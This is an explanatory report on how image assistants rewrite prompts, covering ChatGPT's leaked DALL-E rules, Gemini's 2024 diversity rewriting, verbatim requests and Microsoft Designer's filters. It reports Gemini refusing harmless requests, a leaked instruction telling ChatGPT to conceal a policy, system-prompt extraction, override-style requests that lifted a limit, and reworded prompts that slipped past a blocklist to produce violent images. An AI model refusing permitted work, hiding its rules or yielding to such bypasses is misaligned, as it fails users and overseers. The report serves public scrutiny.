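But the labels do not prove that the ChatGPT leak is genuine. The phrase does not appear in the leaked text, and using it would break the rule on direct terms. Applying it to Homer Simpson would also break the rule on fictional characters. Microsoft probably gave Bing different instructions, perhaps cruder ones. The pictures also do not show how often Bing added such words, because people share the odd results rather than the ordinary ones.

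### How the rules changed

OpenAI kept editing the instructions. Kotrotsos (2023), in *Dalle System prompt 27-11*, posted a copy on 27 November. The ethics researchers Conitzer and Leben published a commentary in February 2024 that quotes two more versions, one that Leben obtained in December 2023 and one from 15 February 2024. The main changes were:

| | October 2023 | 27 November 2023 | February 2024 |
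|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of images | Four | One | One |
| Artists ChatGPT could name | Last work over 100 years old | Latest work before 1912 | Latest work before 1912 |
| Descent and gender | Specify for each person | Specify for each person, with all descents equally likely | No such rule |
| Named public figures | Suggest other ideas, or replace the name | Suggest other ideas, or replace the name | Draw someone of similar gender and physique who does not look like them |

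The new cut-off for artists was about 11 years earlier than the old one. Klimt, who worked until 1918, no longer qualified as an example, and Kotrotsos's copy has Goya in his place. The numbering in that copy jumps from 1 to 3, as if somebody had deleted a rule and not renumbered the rest. Details like these are more likely in a document that people were revising than in a list that a model invented from scratch.

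Kotrotsos's copy already has the 1912 cut-off and a rule that ChatGPT turn copyrighted characters into clearly different ones, alongside the diversity rule. OpenAI had therefore tightened its copyright rules by November. Conitzer and Leben cited the cut-off and the character rule when they wrote that they thought the February rules focused more on keeping OpenAI out of legal trouble, but the larger change in early 2024 was to how ChatGPT described people.

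The November diversity rule called for all descents to have "EQUAL probability". Its six examples included both "Caucasian" and "White", so a model that chose evenly from that list would describe a third of people as white and a sixth as Black. The same version banned the words "various" and "diverse", so ChatGPT could not satisfy the rule with a vague phrase.

Conitzer and Leben used American doctors to illustrate the choices involved in such a rule. Black Americans are about 14% of the population but 6% of doctors. If a generator gave five racial groups equal shares, 20% of its doctors would be Black. It could instead match the population, at 14%, or the profession, at 6%. With no correction, the share might fall below 6% if Black doctors are even rarer in the training pictures than in life. They considered 14% and 6% the best candidates, but acknowledged that one could argue for a higher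 share to compensate for past unfairness. They warned that equal shares can give a fifth of the people in the pictures a trait that only 1% of the population has.

In January 2024, Conitzer noticed that the diversity rule had disappeared. He generated pictures of basketball players and of scientists, and the two writers say the effects of the removal were obvious. They could not be sure why OpenAI had removed the rule, but the controversy over Google's Gemini, which also added ethnic descriptions to requests, cannot have been the reason because it came later.

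Tests from March and April 2024 are consistent with the rule's removal. Baum and Villasenor (*Rendering misrepresentation*, 2024) asked DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times. None of the 20 revised prompts specified ethnicity, gender or age, and every picture showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. Under the old rule, ChatGPT should have specified descent and gender each time.

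Requests for "a group of" people still tended to produce the word "diverse" in the revised prompt, but fewer than half of 20 pictures of a group of rich people showed some diversity. If Baum and Villasenor tested DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, the word may have returned because the ban on it had also been removed. Language models may also just tend to use the word. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) found revised prompts that added "diverse" and terms such as "African" and "Hispanic".

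The removal also explains the best-known reason to doubt the leak. In early 2024, a post with nearly two million views claimed to reveal ChatGPT's system prompt, including the diversity rule. The computer scientist Card tried to reproduce the prompt and got most of the DALL-E instructions, but not that rule. A video from the original poster didn't show the rule either. To explain its absence, Card considered random variation, changes to the prompt, tests of different versions on different users, and fake prompts planted online for the model to learn, but thought it most likely that people were making things up.

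A change of version now seems a much better explanation. The viral wording of the diversity rule matches Kotrotsos's copy from November and Leben's from December almost exactly, and Conitzer saw the rule disappear in January. Planted text is also unlikely, because Leben's copy gives ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff as April 2023, months before DALL-E 3 came out. The poster probably shared an old copy as if it were current. Card was still right that people should not trust a screenshot they cannot reproduce.

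Another disclosure followed in mid-2024, when ChatGPT answered a Reddit user's greeting with its full instructions. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just (accidentally) shared all of its secret rules*, the text was dated 30 June 2024 and still limited ChatGPT to one image per request. OpenAI soon stopped ChatGPT from answering the greeting this way. TechRadar's reporter could still get what appeared to be the same text by another method, but a BGR reporter who tried got only a tidied-up general version.

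Around the same time, ChatGPT told another user that its current personality was called "v2" and described a v3 and a v4. When BGR's reporter asked, it called the other personalities hypothetical. An answer that changes when someone else asks deserves much less trust than a long text that stays the same across accounts.

### What the leak gave attackers and the public

An attacker could learn from the text what the rules didn't cover. For example, the exception for lettering allowed a real name into the generator's prompt, where only later checks could prevent a likeness. The rule on real people also shows that OpenAI had anticipated requests to use a prompt verbatim by October 2023. The February version of that rule, as Conitzer and Leben quote it, no longer mentions such requests.

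A comparison with the system card also suggests which rules existed only as text. One was the limit of one image. TechRadar reported that after the mid-2024 disclosure, some users got several pictures by telling ChatGPT to disregard the limit. This did no harm, but any other rule that exists only in ChatGPT's instructions could fail in the same way. OpenAI also had blocklists and an output classifier for public figures. The system card mentions a list of living artists, which would not include Picasso or Kahlo, so the rule for those two may have existed only in the instructions.

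The leaked text did not include the contents of the blocklists or the thresholds of the classifiers, which would probably have been more useful to an attacker. OpenAI's own testers had found ways around the input checks before the leak. OWASP, a software-security organisation, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

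The leaked instructions showed the public that a 100-year rule applied to requests for an artist's style, such as Kahlo's. Users could not have learned this from the system card, and the instructions directed ChatGPT to "make no mention of this policy". Dated copies also revealed policy changes, such as the end of the diversity rule. Without them, users would have seen only unexplained changes in the pictures.

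Conitzer and Leben considered the argument that such instructions should not exist because they hide problems in the training data that biased pictures would expose. They replied that some content is unacceptable from any system. They accepted that publishing some instructions, such as those about plans for crimes, could help people get around them. But they generally favoured openness, because it lets outsiders find shortcomings and lets companies show one another that they are not cutting corners on safety. They noted that OpenAI did not seem to have tried very hard to hide the DALL-E rules. In 2025, Willison likewise observed that OpenAI mostly no longer seemed to try to keep its system prompts secret.

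Researchers can study rewriting without a leak if they can see the revised prompts. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues sent 8,960 prompts about everyday situations to DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. Some prompts named no country, while others named one and used a language spoken there. The revised prompts for the United States were the most similar to the revised prompts for no named country, while those for non-Western countries repeated a narrow, stereotyped vocabulary. The researchers also gave the original and revised prompts to two generators that had no rewriter, and concluded that rewriting caused stereotypes in the pictures.

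An audit like this shows what a rewriter does, but not whether the company told it to. The leaked rules help show this for OpenAI, which deliberately had ChatGPT add descent and gender in 2023. Most users can't make either check because, as Urman and colleagues point out, the companies return revised prompts through their programming interfaces but do not show them on their websites.

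## Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to its chat assistant Gemini, formerly Bard. Three weeks later it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, because ordinary requests were producing images of soldiers, popes and statesmen of implausible ethnicities. Some users were trying to get embarrassing results, but they didn't need a jailbreak to do so.

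### What users asked for and what they got

Some complaints were about pictures of present-day people. Deedy Das, a former Google engineer, asked for a picture of an Australian person and got three Asian people and a Black person, according to Allyn's NPR radio report *Google races to find a solution*.

Others asked for historical figures. The Washington Post (2024) described a viral post in which a request for a portrait of an American Founding Father returned a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial clothes. A request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man. Robertson reported in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that a journalist at The Verge asked for a German soldier from 1943 and got what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.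 Allyn noted that Gemini blocked requests for Nazi images but accepted a request for a 1940s German soldier.

It is hard to tell how common such results were. AP could not verify which prompts had produced the best-known pictures. Gemini drew white people when a Washington Post reporter asked for, among others, an engineer, a teacher and a handsome man. Robertson got almost exclusively white men for "the Founding Fathers", but a request for a US senator from the 1800s returned what looked like Black and Native American women. A reliable estimate would need many repetitions of the same prompt. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of later generators from Google and OpenAI, ran each of four phrases such as "a person, photorealistic" 400 times per model.

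Gemini also refused some requests inconsistently. The Fox Business article *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes one user's screenshot in which Gemini declined to draw a white family, replying that it could not "generate images that specify ethnicity or race". It did draw a Black family when asked.

### Google's response

On Wednesday 21 February, Google acknowledged inaccuracies in some historical pictures but called Gemini's wide range of people "generally a good thing". Jack Krawczyk, a senior director for Gemini, wrote that Google would keep varying people for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, and would adjust the system for historical ones. The next morning, Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

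Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's fullest explanation on Friday in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He described two errors. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests that clearly should not get a range. Gemini had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, and that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture.

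Other executives added little about the mechanism. In a note to staff reviewed by NPR (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the bias in Gemini's responses unacceptable and promised better evaluations and changes to how Google launches products. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly" to historical figures, according to Mobile World Live. Google co-founder Sergey Brin mostly blamed a lack of thorough testing, Fortune (2024) reported.

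On 26 February, Hassabis expected the feature to return within a "couple of weeks", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024). Six months later, in late August, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that pictures of people would return over the following days with a new generator, Imagen 3. Paying subscribers and business customers got early access, starting in English. Google still excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. The announcement credits technical improvements, better test sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, but does not explain what Google changed in its handling of prompts.

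### Had Gemini added words to the prompts?

Google thus confirmed that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and that the tuning had gone wrong. But "tuning" could mean further training, written instructions to the chat model or a way of choosing among finished pictures. Raghavan's post, which AP called a partial explanation, does not mention prompt rewriting. Many observers concluded that Gemini had added words for ethnicity and gender to users' requests before they reached the generator, Imagen 2. Allyn reported this as fact but named no source.

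The earliest evidence came before the uproar, about two weeks before the pause, when the AI specialist Peter Gostev shared a way to extract the instructions Gemini used when making images, according to McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*. Gostev observed that Gemini explicitly added ethnicities when it modified a user's prompt. An X user later got Gemini to describe a similar system, which Ars Technica judged consistent with how system prompts work (*Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images*, 2024). However, a chat model's description of its own workings is weak evidence, for the same reasons as in the ChatGPT leak.

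Gemini also seems to have revealed part of its instructions without being asked about them. When a user requested a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, it declined and offered a text description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned". The user had mentioned none, as Know Your Meme records. Gemini most likely treated Google's instructions as the user's words, though it may also have made up the remark.

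Google's ImageFX also used Imagen 2, but without Gemini between the user and the generator. When a reporter asked it for people from medieval England, the pictures were historically plausible, according to Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024). This suggests that the problem came from how Gemini handled the request rather than from Imagen 2. But the reporter didn't say how many attempts were made, and Google may have configured the generator differently in the two products.

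Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, suggested another possibility to The Washington Post: Google might have been generating perhaps ten pictures, ranking them by skin tone and showing the top four. Ranking doesn't explain the Founding Fathers well, because it can only select from pictures the generator has already made. If, without added words, one in twenty of Imagen 2's pictures of Founding Fathers showed people who weren't white, the chance of getting at least four such pictures among ten would be about one in a thousand. A viral post may show a rare result, but The Verge's journalist also got a Black man and an Asian woman for the 1943 soldier. Words added to the prompt explain such pictures much more easily.

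This evidence makes prompt rewriting the most likely cause, especially as OpenAI had already used the method. The exact wording of Google's instructions is unconfirmed.

### What a rewriter would have to know

Under the suspected rule, if the user's text u mentions a person but no ethnicity or gender, the rewriter adds one to the revised prompt p. This works reasonably well for "a doctor", because doctors vary and the user has left the choice open. A request for a German soldier from 1943 doesn't mention ethnicity either, so the rule treats it the same way, even though the date and country largely determine the soldier's ethnicity. The rule should add a detail only when the rest of the request leaves it open.

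Gemini's rewriter had to determine what a request implied about the people who belonged in the picture, which is harder than leaving human citizens out of a potato kingdom.

Robertson's request for "a US senator from the 1800s" shows how much knowledge that takes. No woman served in the Senate until 1922, so the women that Gemini drew were wrong. But the rewriter could not make every senator a white man, because Hiram Revels, a Black senator from Mississippi, took office in 1870. Only one other Black senator served before 1900, so a set of four pictures should normally show four white men, though a Black man would be correct for the 1870s. If the user meant 1800 to 1809 rather than the whole century, a Black man would be wrong. Without "from the 1800s", the request is for a present-day senator, and women and people of several ethnicities are all plausible.

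The rewriter would also need to know what the picture is for. A teacher preparing a history lesson wants a historically accurate senator, while a theatre director may want a modern cast in nineteenth-century clothes. Mitchell argued in Time that a system should work out whether a user wants historic or diverse imagery, and that Google had treated all uses the same. The request often does not make the purpose clear, so the assistant may have to ask or default to historical accuracy.

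*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 756 fact-checked cases to measure how much historical accuracy generators lose when a prompt also calls for diversity. It also proposed a remedy in which a language model recalls or looks up the gender and racial make-up of the historical group, and the system gives the generator those facts along with the request. This made the pictures significantly more accurate while preserving diversity.

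Such a method is limited by the historical record it draws on, and some of the pictures that critics mocked are more plausible than they look. The Washington Post pointed out that there is archaeological evidence of Black people living in Viking-era Britain, and that several cardinals seen as possible successors to Pope Francis were Black. A picture of a Black pope is a reasonable response to a request that gives no date, though a picture of a female pope contradicts the rules of the Catholic Church.

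Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to do it in the time available (*Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*). Work on the problem continued after Gemini's feature returned. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), which introduces the DivBench benchmark, reports that existing methods reduce bias in pictures of professions but still tend to add diversity where the context does not call for it.

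### Correcting defaults and hiding the correction

Image generators can misrepresent people even when prompts are not rewritten. DALL-E 2 drew white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director", according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*. In a Washington Post test, Stable Diffusion XL showed only non-white people receiving social services, although 63% of food stamp recipients in the United States were white. Such associations can override explicit wording. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) cites research in which early generators drew people of colour when asked for "a poor white person".

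Variety is also practical, because an assistant with users around the world usually does not know whom a particular user expects to see, and a varied set of pictures is more likely to include a suitable one. Platformer considered this a legitimate reason to edit prompts. Editing is also much cheaper than filtering billions of training pictures or retraining the generator. Mitchell still preferred to fix the data, because selecting it carefully at the start would reduce the need for later corrections.

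These arguments support changing the default, but a company could do so openly. A user who gets a picture of an implausible soldier and cannot see the revised prompt does not know what to correct. Such errors can also mislead because, as Robertson observed, pictures of nineteenth-century women senators erase a real history of discrimination. Google's silence about the mechanism probably did not help, since some users were already treating the pictures as proof of a plot against white people.

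Nate Silver argued that if Google could release a product so far from what its users wanted, people were ceding a lot of influence to a few engineers and executives. Gemini's bias might be progressive, but another company's or government's might not be. This is a stronger objection to hidden rules than to rules in general, because every generator has defaults that result from someone's choices about data and training, but outsiders have more trouble noticing and contesting a rule that isn't disclosed.

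Some products and prototypes leave more of the choice to the user. McKay reported that Adobe adjusted the people in its pictures according to the location in a user's profile, unless the prompt specified an ethnicity. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes a system that makes, for example, ten pictures of a kind doctor, labels the people in them and shows the user the distribution of labels. The user can then set a different distribution, and the system adds matching words to the prompts. Gemini apparently changed prompts in much the same way, but its users had not asked for the changes and could not see them.

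*T-DIG* (2026), which presents a method for varying generated pictures along lines the user requests, warns that people could also use it to produce stereotyped depictions. Most people who want a picture of a doctor will probably never set a distribution, so the company still has to choose a default. It could at least show users the revised prompt. Somebody who had asked for a German soldier from 1943 could then have seen the added words and asked Gemini to remove them.

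## Requests to pass a prompt on word for word

A user who dislikes the words a rewriter adds can ask it to pass the prompt on unchanged (a verbatim request). For a while, OpenAI and Microsoft published a sentence that developers could use to make such a request.

### Why a rewriter tends to comply

Companies train language models to follow instructions, and the rewriter receives the user's instructions and the company's in one text. The company usually wants its own to take precedence when the two conflict, but a request to pass a prompt on word for word doesn't obviously conflict with anything. It doesn't have to mention forbidden content, and it resembles other requests that a good rewriter should follow, such as one for a plain background. The rewriter may also treat the company's general instruction to add detail as a default for users who have expressed no preference.

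A company can tell its assistant how to handle these requests. OpenAI, for example, instructed ChatGPT to replace real people's names even if the user had asked for an unchanged prompt. But ChatGPT had to apply the rule itself, so the rule could only make it less likely to pass such a prompt on word for word.

When the rewriter complies, it makes none of its usual edits. The prompt keeps the names of public figures and brands, and the generator uses its defaults for people whose appearance the user didn't specify. A short prompt also stays short, although DALL-E 3 worked best with long ones.

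The filters still apply to a prompt passed on word for word, and a verbatim request can even help the input filter. On Azure, Microsoft filtered the prompt after rewriting, so a celebrity's name that the rewriter would have removed stayed in a verbatim prompt, and the filter could block it. Users who bluntly ask for a forbidden picture may therefore gain little from having their prompt passed on unchanged.

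The greater risk comes from descriptions that fit only one famous person or cartoon character but contain nothing a word filter would recognise. A rewriter might have made such a description vaguer. When the prompt is passed on word for word, protection depends on the output filter, which on Azure did not check for public figures by default.

In an experiment by Jahani and colleagues, one group's prompts went to DALL-E 3 with a hidden request to use them word for word, but OpenAI's safety system still rejected some prompts. When the researchers later generated extra pictures for their analysis, they resubmitted rejected prompts up to 50 times but still had to drop 305 prompts from the DALL-E 2 and verbatim groups because they could not get enough pictures. The participants were copying harmless stock images, so many of these rejections were probably over-refusals.

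### What developers saw

ChatGPT users and developers could both compare the revised prompt with their own, and some developers were unhappy with what they found.

One developer started the thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission* on OpenAI's developer forum after asking for an acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees. GPT-4 had expanded the seven-word prompt to 91 words, adding pollen on the bees' bodies, a soft blue sky and wispy clouds. The developer found the picture beautiful but too busy, and sent the prompt again with a short instruction not to revise it, but GPT-4 still revised it.

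A member of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 team then replied with two suggestions, one for very simple prompts and one for prompts that were already long and detailed. The first worked for the sunflower prompt, but with the second, GPT-4 produced another elaborate description, in which the leaves surrounded the flower like knights guarding a castle. The staff member had expected this, because the second suggestion described the prompt as already detailed, which the sunflower prompt wasn't. GPT-4's compliance apparently depended partly on the content of the prompt.

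Other developers tried their own wordings, with mixed results. One recommended a method that failed for the next person who tried it, who had used a fairly short prompt. A ChatGPT user reported repeated success but usually got only one picture per request. That fits the rule that ChatGPT's captions should differ from one another, since it cannot write several different captions and also leave the user's wording unchanged.

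Developers in the thread had different complaints. One had asked for OpenAI's logo on a green background. The revised prompt described an emblem representing openness and artificial intelligence, and the picture showed a green coin with a dollar sign. The developer considered this a quality problem, but the rewriter had probably applied its rule to describe brands generically. A switch to turn off rewriting would have given another developer a plainer sunflower, but it would also have lifted the brand rule for this one.

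Developers could see the revised prompt, but people who used their apps saw it only if the developer chose to show it. Tech Policy Press's *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”* points out that a developer can also add instructions that alter a user's request. A request might therefore change twice before it reached DALL-E 3.

### How the documentation changed

OpenAI explained in its developer guide *What’s new with DALL·E-3?* that GPT-4 rewrote every prompt and that developers could not yet disable this. It added that they could get "a high level of fidelity" by including instructions to the rewriter in the prompt.

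OpenAI's main documentation was more specific. According to a developer who quoted it in the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, it said that prompts were rewritten for safety and to add detail, and it supplied a sentence for bringing the result closer to the original request. OpenAI had published such a sentence by mid-December 2023, when Jahani and colleagues based their hidden instruction on it.

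Microsoft's help page on prompt transformation contained the same sentence in 2024, but later editions did not. The middle edition in this table is undated, but a search index dates it to October 2024.

| | Mid-2024 | October 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting to turn rewriting off | None "at this time" | Not mentioned | None; customers cannot disable or customise it |
| Sentence for reducing rewriting | Printed twice | Absent | Absent |
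| Safety role of rewriting | Steers the model away from listed content | Steers the model away from listed content | Guidance intended to reduce requests for such content |

In the mid-2024 edition, Microsoft called rewriting "essential for responsible and high-quality generations" but also showed customers how to avoid most of it. It told them in one place to put the sentence after the prompt and in another to put it before. It promised minimal rewriting, but warned that the system might still alter details. Microsoft said it offered the sentence because some customers needed less embellishment, and it encouraged them to compare results with and without it. It was evidently thinking about picture quality, although the sentence could also weaken the safety edits described on the same page.

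By 2026, Microsoft was stating that customers could not disable prompt rewriting. Azure had no off switch in 2024 either, so the definite change is that Microsoft stopped publishing a way around rewriting. The newer text is not evidence that the rewriter had stopped following verbatim requests, and customers can no longer test this on Azure because Microsoft has retired DALL-E 3 there. Microsoft did not explain the edit on the page, but it later sued over de3u, a tool that could suppress prompt revision.

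The 2026 edition also makes a more modest claim about safety than Microsoft had made before, and refers readers to the content filters for enforcement. This claim is more accurate, because users could sometimes word their requests in ways that bypassed the safeguard.

OpenAI now gives developers two routes to its image generators. With the Responses API, which is designed for conversations, a chat model revises the prompt and returns the revision. With the Image API, developers send a prompt directly to the image model. According to OpenAI's *Images*, a reference page for developers, the Image API does not return a revised prompt for the current generators. This suggests, but does not prove, that no separate model rewrites the prompt on that route. OpenAI filters prompts and pictures on both routes. If it blocks a request, the error message can show whether the input or the output caused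 the problem. Developers can also choose a less restrictive filter setting.

Google provides a setting that turns off prompt rewriting for its Imagen generators, but warns that using it may affect the quality of the pictures and how closely they match the prompt. With rewriting on, Google returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. Developers who write prompts of 30 words or more, and who may care most about exact wording, therefore cannot check how their prompts were changed.

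### How much rewriting cost users who knew what they wanted

The experiment by Jahani and colleagues shows an innocent reason for wanting a prompt passed on word for word. English speakers in the United States each tried to reproduce one of 15 target pictures, five each from business and marketing, graphic design, and architectural photography. One picture showed a woman in a surgical mask and black gloves holding a basket of groceries.

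Participants had 25 minutes for their ten or more attempts. They saw the target beside their own attempts in a window resembling ChatGPT, but the generator did not remember earlier prompts. Each participant received $4, and those whose best picture ranked in the top fifth received another $8, so they had a good reason to try. The final analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. (The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*, based on an earlier version of the paper, gives 1,891 people.)

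One group used DALL-E 2, another used DALL-E 3 with its normal rewriting, and a third, the verbatim group, used DALL-E 3 with the hidden request to pass prompts on word for word. GPT-4 still changed 59% of the verbatim group's prompts. On a text-matching score where 100 means an exact match, the revised prompts averaged 77 across the whole verbatim group and 44 in the group with normal rewriting. The verbatim prompts that GPT-4 did change averaged 61, so its changes to them were lighter than under normal rewriting.

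The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten pictures from it, because a single picture can be good or bad by chance. They measured the cosine similarity between the CLIP representations of each picture and the target, as Betker and colleagues had done for pictures and captions, and averaged the ten results. They repeated the main comparisons between the generators with DreamSim, a measure designed to match human judgments of visual similarity, and got similar results.

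To find out why DALL-E 3 with little rewriting beat DALL-E 2, the researchers took the prompts that people had written for each generator and ran them on the other one as well. Let Q(m, P) be the average score when generator m makes pictures from a set of prompts P, with P2 for prompts written by DALL-E 2 users and P3 for prompts written by users of DALL-E 3 in the verbatim group. The total improvement then splits into two parts:

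Q(3, P3) − Q(2, P2) = [Q(3, P2) − Q(2, P2)] + [Q(3, P3) − Q(3, P2)]

The first bracket shows the gain from giving old prompts to the new generator, and the second shows the gain from people adapting their prompts to it. The table shows each combination's lead over DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| Who wrote the prompts | What made the pictures | Lead in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 3, little rewriting | 0.0084 |
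| DALL-E 3 users, little rewriting | DALL-E 3, little rewriting | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 users, little rewriting | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (could be chance) |
| DALL-E 3 users, normal rewriting | DALL-E 3, normal rewriting | 0.0069 |

The better generator thus accounted for about half (51%) of the improvement, and people's adaptation accounted for the rest (0.0079). The split depends on the measure. Adaptation's share was 45% with DreamSim and 56% when the researchers adjusted the CLIP scores for differences between targets and attempts.

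People adapted to DALL-E 3 mainly by writing longer prompts. Their prompts were 24% longer than those of DALL-E 2 users and had about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably useful description rather than padding. They were also more likely to refine their previous prompt than to start afresh. Participants did not know which generator they had, so they must have been responding to the pictures. The longer prompts gave no measurable benefit on the older DALL-E 2.

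Normal rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's lead. The Decoder noted that people who used DALL-E 3 with rewriting gained less than the 0.0084 that came from running prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 without most of the rewriting. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it means that rewriting cancelled roughly as much as users had gained by adapting their prompts.

Jahani and colleagues warn that hidden rewriting can interfere with the strategies people develop as they learn to use a model. Their additional analyses suggest a simpler explanation for much of the loss, which is that rewriting made the pictures less faithful to what people wrote. The verbatim group was already ahead of the rewriting group on the first attempt, before anyone could have learned from a result. The two groups also wrote prompts of similar length and changed them by similar amounts between attempts,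 so rewriting apparently did not stop people from adapting.

It may also have made learning harder. When a prompt happened to produce a better picture than it usually would, participants tended to keep more of it in their next attempt, and they could not tell whether luck or good wording was responsible. A rewriter that produces different text on each run adds another source of luck, and these participants could not see the revised prompt to check what had changed.

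### Limits of the experiment

The verbatim group still had more than half its prompts changed, so a comparison with no rewriting at all would probably have shown a larger loss. The researchers did not rerun the rewriting group's prompts without rewriting, so they cannot fully separate the effect of rewriting from differences in what the two groups wrote. However, random assignment and similar prompt lengths make a large difference between the groups' prompts unlikely.

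The size of rewriting's remaining advantage over DALL-E 2 is also uncertain. In the main analysis, the rewriting group had a small but statistically significant lead. In another analysis planned in advance, it clearly beat the DALL-E 2 group only on each person's best attempt, not on first attempts or on average.

The result applies most directly to people with a definite picture in mind, such as a designer matching a client's sketch. The experiment did not measure whether people preferred the pictures made from rewritten prompts, and the researchers do not conclude that automatic rewriting is always harmful.

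Unlike ChatGPT users, participants could not discuss their pictures with an assistant or read the revised prompts. The researchers also used DALL-E 3's "natural" style, whereas ChatGPT used the more dramatic "vivid" one, according to OpenAI. They studied one generator over a single session of less than half an hour, and a later rewriter might follow users' intentions better. They did not test which of GPT-4's edits made the results worse. An instruction to keep every stated detail and add nothing might have prevented most of the harm, unless it came from small changes in emphasis, which are harder to forbid.

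The experiment supports giving users control over their wording, but it does not measure how much safety a company gives up by doing so. The targets were harmless, and the researchers did not count forbidden pictures in any group.

### An official switch or mandatory rewriting

A published sentence that reduces rewriting is an odd compromise between these options. In the experiment, GPT-4 left 41% of prompts unchanged when given a version of the sentence, and altered the rest. The sentence is therefore a poor substitute for a setting if a user needs exact wording, because it fails more often than it works. It also lets many prompts through unedited, which is a problem for a company that relies on rewriting for safety. GPT-4 may have been stricter with prompts that broke a content rule, but that would need testing before anyone relied on it.

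A switch that turns off rewriting makes the outcome predictable. The company can also see which requests skipped the rewriter, so it can apply stricter filters to them or restrict the setting to certain customers. Google's switch is easier to justify because Google presents its rewriter only as a way to improve pictures, and if rewriting has no safety role, turning it off removes no safeguard.

For DALL-E 3, a switch would have required filters to take over the rewriter's safety work, which they could have done only in part. A filter can block a prompt that names LeBron James, but it cannot change the prompt to ask for an unnamed basketball player, so some users would have received a refusal instead of a picture. Filters also cannot vary people's appearance across many requests, because no single picture of a white doctor breaks a rule. The output filter would also have needed to recognise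 public figures and protected characters that the prompt described but did not name.

Mandatory rewriting keeps those benefits, but it only guarantees that every request passes through the rewriter. If the rewriter can leave the text unchanged, the company still needs the same filters. This weakens the case for making everyone accept rewriting, especially when it disadvantages people who have worked hard on their prompts.

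A better design would let users turn off added detail while the company kept a narrow set of safety edits, such as removing real people's names. The developer who wanted a plain sunflower suggested much the same on OpenAI's forum, accepting rewriting for safety when necessary but objecting to the extra complexity. The safety edits should preferably be a separate step, because a single rewriter might confuse the two sets of instructions. The extra step would take time, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for not adding a second rewrite to ChatGPT in 2023, but simply removing names might not need a large model.

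The product could also show the user its rewritten prompt before making the picture. Google does this in the web console for Imagen, where a user can ask for a more detailed prompt, edit it and then decide whether to use it. The extra click would annoy many people who want a quick picture, but users can remove the wispy clouds themselves instead of relying on a language model to leave them out.

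## Microsoft Designer and Copilot Designer, January to March 2024

Microsoft also offered DALL-E 3 to the public for free, in its own wrapper (the filters, instructions and other software that a company puts around a model). Two episodes in early 2024 exposed weaknesses in that wrapper. In January, AI-made sexual images (deepfakes) of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media, and reporters linked them to a Microsoft tool. In March, a Microsoft engineer told a US regulator that the tool produced harmful pictures even in response to innocent requests.

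The tool had several names. Microsoft launched it as Bing Image Creator in March 2023 and added DALL-E 3 around the start of October. In a description of its Copilot assistant, Microsoft (2024) called the image tool Designer and said it was available through its own page or through Copilot. Press coverage in March 2024 mostly used the name Copilot Designer.

### Two warnings in late 2023

Journalists had already found gaps in the filters. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023), an October investigation into racist propaganda made with the tool, describes two controls. The tool refused some prompts at once, apparently because they contained words on a fixed list, and withheld some pictures after starting to make them. The list covered the best-known terms for a subject, but more specific terms often produced pictures. When Bellingcat asked OpenAI about this, a spokesperson replied that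 Microsoft implemented its own safety measures for DALL-E 3.

In the Washington Post column *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023), Geoffrey Fowler reports that Josh McDuffie, who makes provocative AI art, found a wording that produced images of graphic violence against politicians, women and ethnic minorities. McDuffie submitted it to a Microsoft programme that paid up to $15,000 for flaws in Bing's AI. Microsoft rejected the report because it did not meet the company's requirements for a security vulnerability, and then rejected a second version. Fowler submitted the same wording, and Microsoft rejected it for the same reason.

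Microsoft blocked the wording only after Fowler called its chief communications officer. The company wrote in early December that it would also catch similar prompts. McDuffie then changed a few words, and the tool again drew people with injured necks and faces, though with less blood.

### Which tool made the pictures of Swift

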